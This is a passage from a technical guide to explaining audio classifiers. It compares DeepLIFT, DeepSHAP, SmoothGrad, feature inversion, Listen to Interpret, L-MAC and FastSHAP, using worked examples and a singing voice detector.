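The penalty works only if there are more nearby points than the surrogate can fit exactly. With ten segments, the surrogate has 11 adjustable numbers, so the program would have to run the network on at least 12 masked copies of every training example. Plumb and colleagues reduce this computation with a version that varies one randomly chosen feature at a time, but it improved the measures less on average than the full version.

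The ExpO experiments used tables of features and created nearby points by adding random noise. For an audio network, a developer would probably need to create masked copies instead, using the same components and fill as the later explanations. ExpO would then make a linear surrogate more accurate on those copies, but the network could still treat the fill as evidence against singing. The developer would still have to test the retrained network on inputs with a known cause, as with any other network.

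## When to use the network's gradients and internal layers instead

Masking uses only a network's outputs. An analyst who has the network's weights can also start from an output and work backwards through the layers. A single backward pass takes about as long as one or two ordinary runs, and it gives a value for each of the 9,200 cells in the singing voice network's input. Masking can take a thousand runs for just ten segments.

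The simplest such value is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one cell changes by a tiny amount. A tree's gradient is almost always zero, because its output is constant until a feature crosses a threshold. A forest's output has more steps but is also flat between them. A network multiplies, adds and applies sloping functions, so a tiny change in a cell usually produces a small change in the output. Training relies on the same property to adjust the weights.

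A network's gradient can still be zero where the evidence is strong. This happens in the detector described earlier, with output $\min(1, a + b)$, when each of two blocks contains enough evidence by itself. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) call this problem saturation, and designed DeepLIFT to deal with it, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

### How DeepLIFT assigns credit

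DeepLIFT, as described earlier, compares the network's response to an input with its response to a reference input and passes the difference backwards. It does so using multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that caused it, so it works like a gradient for a large change instead of a tiny one. Three rules are enough for a simple network:

- **Linear rule.** In a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight.
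- **Rescale rule.** For a function with one input, the multiplier is the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input.
- **Chain rule.** The program multiplies the multipliers along each path through the network and adds up the paths.

A network can compute $\min(1, a+b)$ as $1 - h$, where $h = \max(0,\, 1 - a - b)$. Both blocks, $a$ and $b$, are 1 in the original and 0 in the reference. From the reference to the original, the sum inside the brackets falls from 1 to −1, and $h$ falls from 1 to 0, so the Rescale multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. Each block has a weight of −1 in the sum, and $h$ has a weight of −1 in the output, so each block contributes (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. The two contributions add up to the output difference of 1, and here they equal the Shapley values.

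The reference serves the same purpose as the fill in a masked copy. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing it based on what the analyst wants to measure differences against. They used a blank background for handwritten digits. For DNA sequences, they used average letter frequencies or averaged the results over shuffled copies of the sequence. For a normalized spectrogram, an all-zero reference represents average sound, not silence.

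### DeepSHAP and its errors

The Rescale rule fails on a network whose output depends on having both inputs. Take $\min(a, b)$ with $a = 3$, $b = 2$ and a reference of zeros. The output is 2 with both inputs present and 0 with either one missing, so each has a Shapley value of 1. A network can compute this function as $a - \max(0, a - b)$. The Rescale multiplier for the max term is 1, so $a$ gets 3 − 3 = 0 and $b$, the smaller input, gets the full 2.

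Shrikumar and colleagues added another rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. It treats the positive and negative contributions to a neuron as two separate groups. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) describes this as computing exact Shapley values for the two groups and then passing them back linearly. In the example, the group values are 2 and −1, so $a$ and $b$ each get a credit of 1. RevealCancel takes more computation than Rescale.

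DeepSHAP applies this idea more widely. Lundberg and Lee compute Shapley values for each small component of the network, turn them into multipliers and combine them with the chain rule, using the average input as the reference. One such component is max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. For the values 5, 4 and 0, the gradient gives all the credit to the first. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, because either of the first two values could have supplied the first four units. Lundberg and Lee gave 52 people a similar problem, in which three men earned money according to the highest score any of them achieved. The participants divided the money in a way that was much closer to the Shapley values than to the other methods' results.

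DeepSHAP can also average over many references, as interventional TreeSHAP averages over background examples. But TreeSHAP is exact for each background example, while DeepSHAP is exact only in special cases, such as a fully linear network. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) attributes DeepSHAP's bias to the chain rule and the local approximations. Credit can be correct within each component and still be wrong for the whole network, because the order in which inputs arrive can matter across several layers at once. The paper also describes DASP, an alternative that had a lower bias in experiments but needs at least one run per input feature, which means at least 9,200 runs for the singing voice spectrogram.

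A segment's score from adding up its cells' DeepSHAP values can also differ from its KernelSHAP value, without either being wrong. Suppose a network outputs 1 only if three cells are all present, two of them in segment 1 and one in segment 2. Each cell has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the cells in segment 1 add up to 2/3. If the segments themselves are the components, each gets 1/2.

DeepSHAP's advantage is speed. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) used DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP to explain a network's predictions for 1,000 small photographs, each divided into 196 patches. DeepSHAP took 5.4 minutes and KernelSHAP took 454. The researchers then removed patches, starting with the most important, and averaged the network's accuracy along the way, so a lower score was better. DeepSHAP scored 0.65 and KernelSHAP 0.64. This near-tie does not show that DeepSHAP is accurate, because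 KernelSHAP ran with its default settings and its own values may have contained a lot of sampling error.

DeepSHAP and TreeSHAP also work together. If a network extracts features from a sound and boosted trees use them to classify it, TreeSHAP can divide the prediction among the features, and the DeepLIFT rules can pass those shares back through the network. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* proposes this approach for chains of different models.

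### LIME with small changes

One version of LIME estimates a gradient without using the network's weights. C-LIME, mentioned earlier, fits a linear surrogate to noisy copies of the input, while SmoothGrad averages the gradient over such copies. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that with unlimited copies, the two methods give the same weights:

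$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\operatorname{cov}\big(a, f(a)\big)$$

Here $a$ is a noisy copy of the input, $f$ is the network and $\Sigma$ describes the spread of the noise. If the noise is independent and equally strong in every cell, a cell's weight is the covariance between its value and the output, divided by the variance of the noise.

The theorem requires continuous features, and both methods must draw copies from the same Gaussian distribution centred on the input. C-LIME must also count all copies equally and have no penalty on its weights. SLIME meets none of these conditions, because it switches whole components on and off. The partial agreement between SLIME and saliency maps in the 2017 study is therefore not evidence for or against the theorem.

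The theorem is stated for any function, but it fails for a tree. Suppose the tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold and the input lies exactly on it. With noise of standard deviation 1, C-LIME gives a slope of about 0.40, because noisy copies of the input above the threshold get an output of 1 and those below get 0. SmoothGrad gives 0, because the gradient is zero at almost every copy. The proof uses a lemma that requires the function to have no such jumps, and ordinary networks meet that requirement.

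For a network with available weights, SmoothGrad is a better choice than C-LIME. In theory, SmoothGrad's number of copies grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while C-LIME's grows slightly faster than the number of features. With 9,200 cells, C-LIME's regression needs at least 9,201 copies to have a unique solution. SmoothGrad also converged faster in the paper's experiments.

### Reconstructing the input from the last layer

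Gradients describe the effects of small changes, and a map of 9,200 gradients is often too noisy to interpret. In *What are You Listening to?*, Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2018) used feature inversion to look for whole regions instead. The last hidden layer of their singing voice network reduces each excerpt to 64 numbers. They trained a second network to reconstruct the spectrogram from those numbers, using about 100,000 examples from the Jamendo training songs. Many excerpts can produce the same 64 numbers, so the reconstruction is a kind of average of them.

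To explain a prediction, the program scales the reconstruction from 0 to 1 and keeps the cells of the original where the reconstruction exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, it kept about 45% of the cells, and the network gave the masked version the same label as the original for about 80% of some 3,000 test excerpts from Jamendo. Agreement on about 3,500 excerpts from the RWC collection was similar at this threshold, but about ten percentage points lower at higher ones.

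The regions preserved the label in 80% of cases, compared with 40% when the researchers masked the whole excerpt. The study did not test regions of the same size chosen at random or only for loudness, which might also have preserved many labels.

The method also assumes that a cell with a high value in the reconstruction is important, but the value could be high only because most music is loud at that frequency. In one instrumental excerpt, the method highlighted everything below about 900 Hz, which is consistent with either explanation. The reconstruction also depends only on the 64 numbers, not on how the network uses them to choose a class, so it may include information that the last layer preserves but that does not affect the answer.

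### Listen to Interpret

Later methods train the second network to account for the decision as well. Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, build explanations from a fixed dictionary of sound patterns. They use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a spectrogram $X$ as a product:

$$X \approx WH$$

Each column of $W$ is a pattern of frequencies, and the matching row of $H$ gives that pattern's strength at each moment. Parekh and colleagues learned 100 patterns from ESC-50, a collection of five-second recordings in 50 classes, such as dog barks and rain.

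An interpreter network takes the outputs of the classifier's last three convolutional blocks and estimates $H$. It is trained mainly so that the estimate can reconstruct the sound through $W$ and a single linear layer can predict the classifier's output from the pattern strengths. This layer is also a linear surrogate, but it uses the same weights for every recording, whereas LIME fits new weights each time. A pattern's relevance is its pooled strength times its weight for the class. The program then filters the recording to extract the relevant patterns and plays them.

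The interpreter's top class matched the classifier's for only 65.7% of recordings, or 73.3% in a variant that pooled over time differently. When the two disagreed, the interpreter was explaining a decision the classifier had not made. Removing the relevant patterns lowered the classifier's probability by a median of 0.113 at the most inclusive setting and 0.002 at the strictest. Removing the same number of random patterns had almost no effect, so the selected patterns did matter, though usually not much.

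Fifteen listeners, judging explanations for recordings of city noise, preferred Listen to Interpret's for music, dogs and alert signals, and SLIME's for machinery impacts. Parekh and colleagues caution that how understandable an explanation is may be unrelated to how faithful it is. *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2023) extends the design to classifiers that are interpretable from the start, rather than explained afterwards.

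### Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers

Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, dropped the dictionary. Their method, L-MAC, trains a decoder that reads four deep layers of the classifier and outputs a mask $M$ for the spectrogram $X$:

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{in}}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(M \odot X), y\big) - \lambda_{\text{out}}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-M) \odot X), y\big) + R(M)$$

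Here $f$ is the fixed classifier, $y$ is the class it chose, $\theta$ denotes the decoder's weights and $\odot$ is cell-by-cell multiplication. $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the classifier confidently chooses $y$. The first term favours masks that keep the evidence for $y$, the second favours masks that leave none of that evidence outside, and $R$ favours small masks. The mask applies to the original transform, so an analyst can listen to the result.

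An optional fine-tuning stage pushes the kept sound closer to the original recording to improve its quality. The table shows results for mixtures of two ESC-50 recordings and 15 listeners' ratings of five such mixtures.

| Method | Mixtures where the kept part raised confidence | Average loss of confidence | Listeners' rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 60.6% | 4.8% | 64.0 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned | 45.9% | 8.1% | 67.2 |
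| Grad-CAM | 14.1% | 17.6% | Not rated |
| Listen to Interpret | 5.0% | 25.7% | 50.8 |

Listeners rated the fine-tuned version slightly higher, but it did worse on both measures of faithfulness. Anyone choosing by the listening test alone would therefore have picked the less faithful explanations.

L-MAC outscores the other methods partly because its training objective is almost the same as these measures. García-Peguinho and colleagues cite evidence of another problem, that a classifier may infer the class from the shape of a mask. L-MAC's decoder could exploit this because it reads layers that already contain the classifier's decision. It could learn to produce a mask whose shape makes the classifier output "dog" whether or not the kept cells contain the bark.

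Paissan and colleagues also removed the highlighted cells from the data and trained a new classifier, whose accuracy fell faster than when they removed random cells. This is good evidence that the cells contain information about the class, but not that the original classifier used it. In another check, they replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer. L-MAC's masks changed, while Grad-CAM's maps barely changed. The change in L-MAC's masks is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decoder given random values it was never trained on will probably output a different mask whatever it has learned.

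### Successors and a test across several networks

Two later papers adapt L-MAC. *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (2024) covers classifiers that compare a sound with written labels. Its decoder takes both the label and the sound as input, and its training uses the similarity between the label and the masked sound. *LMAC-TD* (2024) produces the explanation as a waveform. Listenability again influenced the choice of settings, which the researchers made partly by judging the audio quality themselves.

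Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *AGRI-Fidelity*, address a problem that better masks can't solve. A network that detects sick chickens may rely on the hum of a ventilator, and a faithful explanation will then highlight the hum. Their test uses four networks of similar accuracy and marks the most important cells for each. It counts the cells on which the networks agree, then shifts each network's marks by a random amount in time and counts again:

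$$\text{FDR} = \frac{\text{average agreement after shifting} + 1}{\text{observed agreement} + 1}$$

FDR stands for false discovery rate. If all four networks mark a steady hum in 100 frames of one band, shifting the marks doesn't change how many coincide, so the rate is 101/101, or 1. If they all mark the same short cough, covering 50 of 1,000 cells, the shifted marks almost never coincide, so the rate is about 1/51, or 0.02. An explanation counts as reliable if this rate is low and masking the cells the networks agree on lowers their confidence.

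The test detects only constant sounds, so it can miss other false clues. In the replay detection dataset, for example, the telltale sounds came at the start of the recording, so four networks that relied on them would all mark the same moment and pass the test.

### FastSHAP

FastSHAP trains a network to output Shapley values directly. Jethani and colleagues call it an explainer model, and its training loss is KernelSHAP's regression extended to all inputs at once:

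$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\big(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $v_x(S)$ is the output for input $x$ with only the components in $S$ present, and $\phi_i(x;\theta)$ is the explainer's value for component $i$. The program samples masks with the probabilities given by KernelSHAP's kernel. KernelSHAP solves a new regression for every input, whereas FastSHAP trains one set of weights $\theta$ for all inputs, so training doesn't require true Shapley values. If the explainer's values for ten components add up to 0.7 and the actual difference in output is 0.8, the program can add 0.01 to each value. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never moves the values further from the true Shapley values.

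On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy. On the small photographs, FastSHAP took 694 minutes to train and then explained 1,000 photographs in about two seconds. Including training, FastSHAP becomes faster overall than KernelSHAP after about 1,500 photographs, and faster than DeepSHAP after about 130,000.

By default, $v_x(S)$ comes from a separate network trained to imitate the original on masked inputs. This avoids much of the problem of filling masked regions with unfamiliar values, but the resulting explanations describe the imitation, not the original network. The experiments did not include sound, so an analyst with a ten-segment singing detector could test the explainer by running all 1,024 masks on a hundred excerpts and comparing the exact values with its estimates.

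### Choosing by circumstance

| Circumstance | Suitable method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the network's outputs are available | LIME or KernelSHAP | Several fills and repeated runs |
| About ten components and few predictions | Every mask, even if the weights are available | Several fills |
| Weights available, and detail needed for each cell | DeepSHAP, or SmoothGrad for small changes | Several references, and removal of the top regions |
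| Many thousands of predictions from one network | FastSHAP | Exact values for a sample of inputs |
| Result must be audible, and a program can separate the sources | audioLIME | Leakage between stems |
| Result must be audible, and no separator suits the sounds | L-MAC or Listen to Interpret | The decoder itself |

FastSHAP needs only the explained model's outputs, so it also works on forests, but it requires a set of typical inputs for training. L-MAC and Listen to Interpret require the classifier's hidden layers.

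A learned decoder or explainer is a deep network, with its own training errors and possible shortcuts. It can also fail without warning on recordings unlike its training data. An analyst should therefore test it on criteria it was not trained to meet. For L-MAC, the analyst can apply the mask for a "dog" recording to noise and to recordings without dogs. If the classifier still outputs "dog", the shape of the mask is producing that output. The analyst can also train a second decoder from a different random start and compare the masks. The removal tests described earlier also apply.
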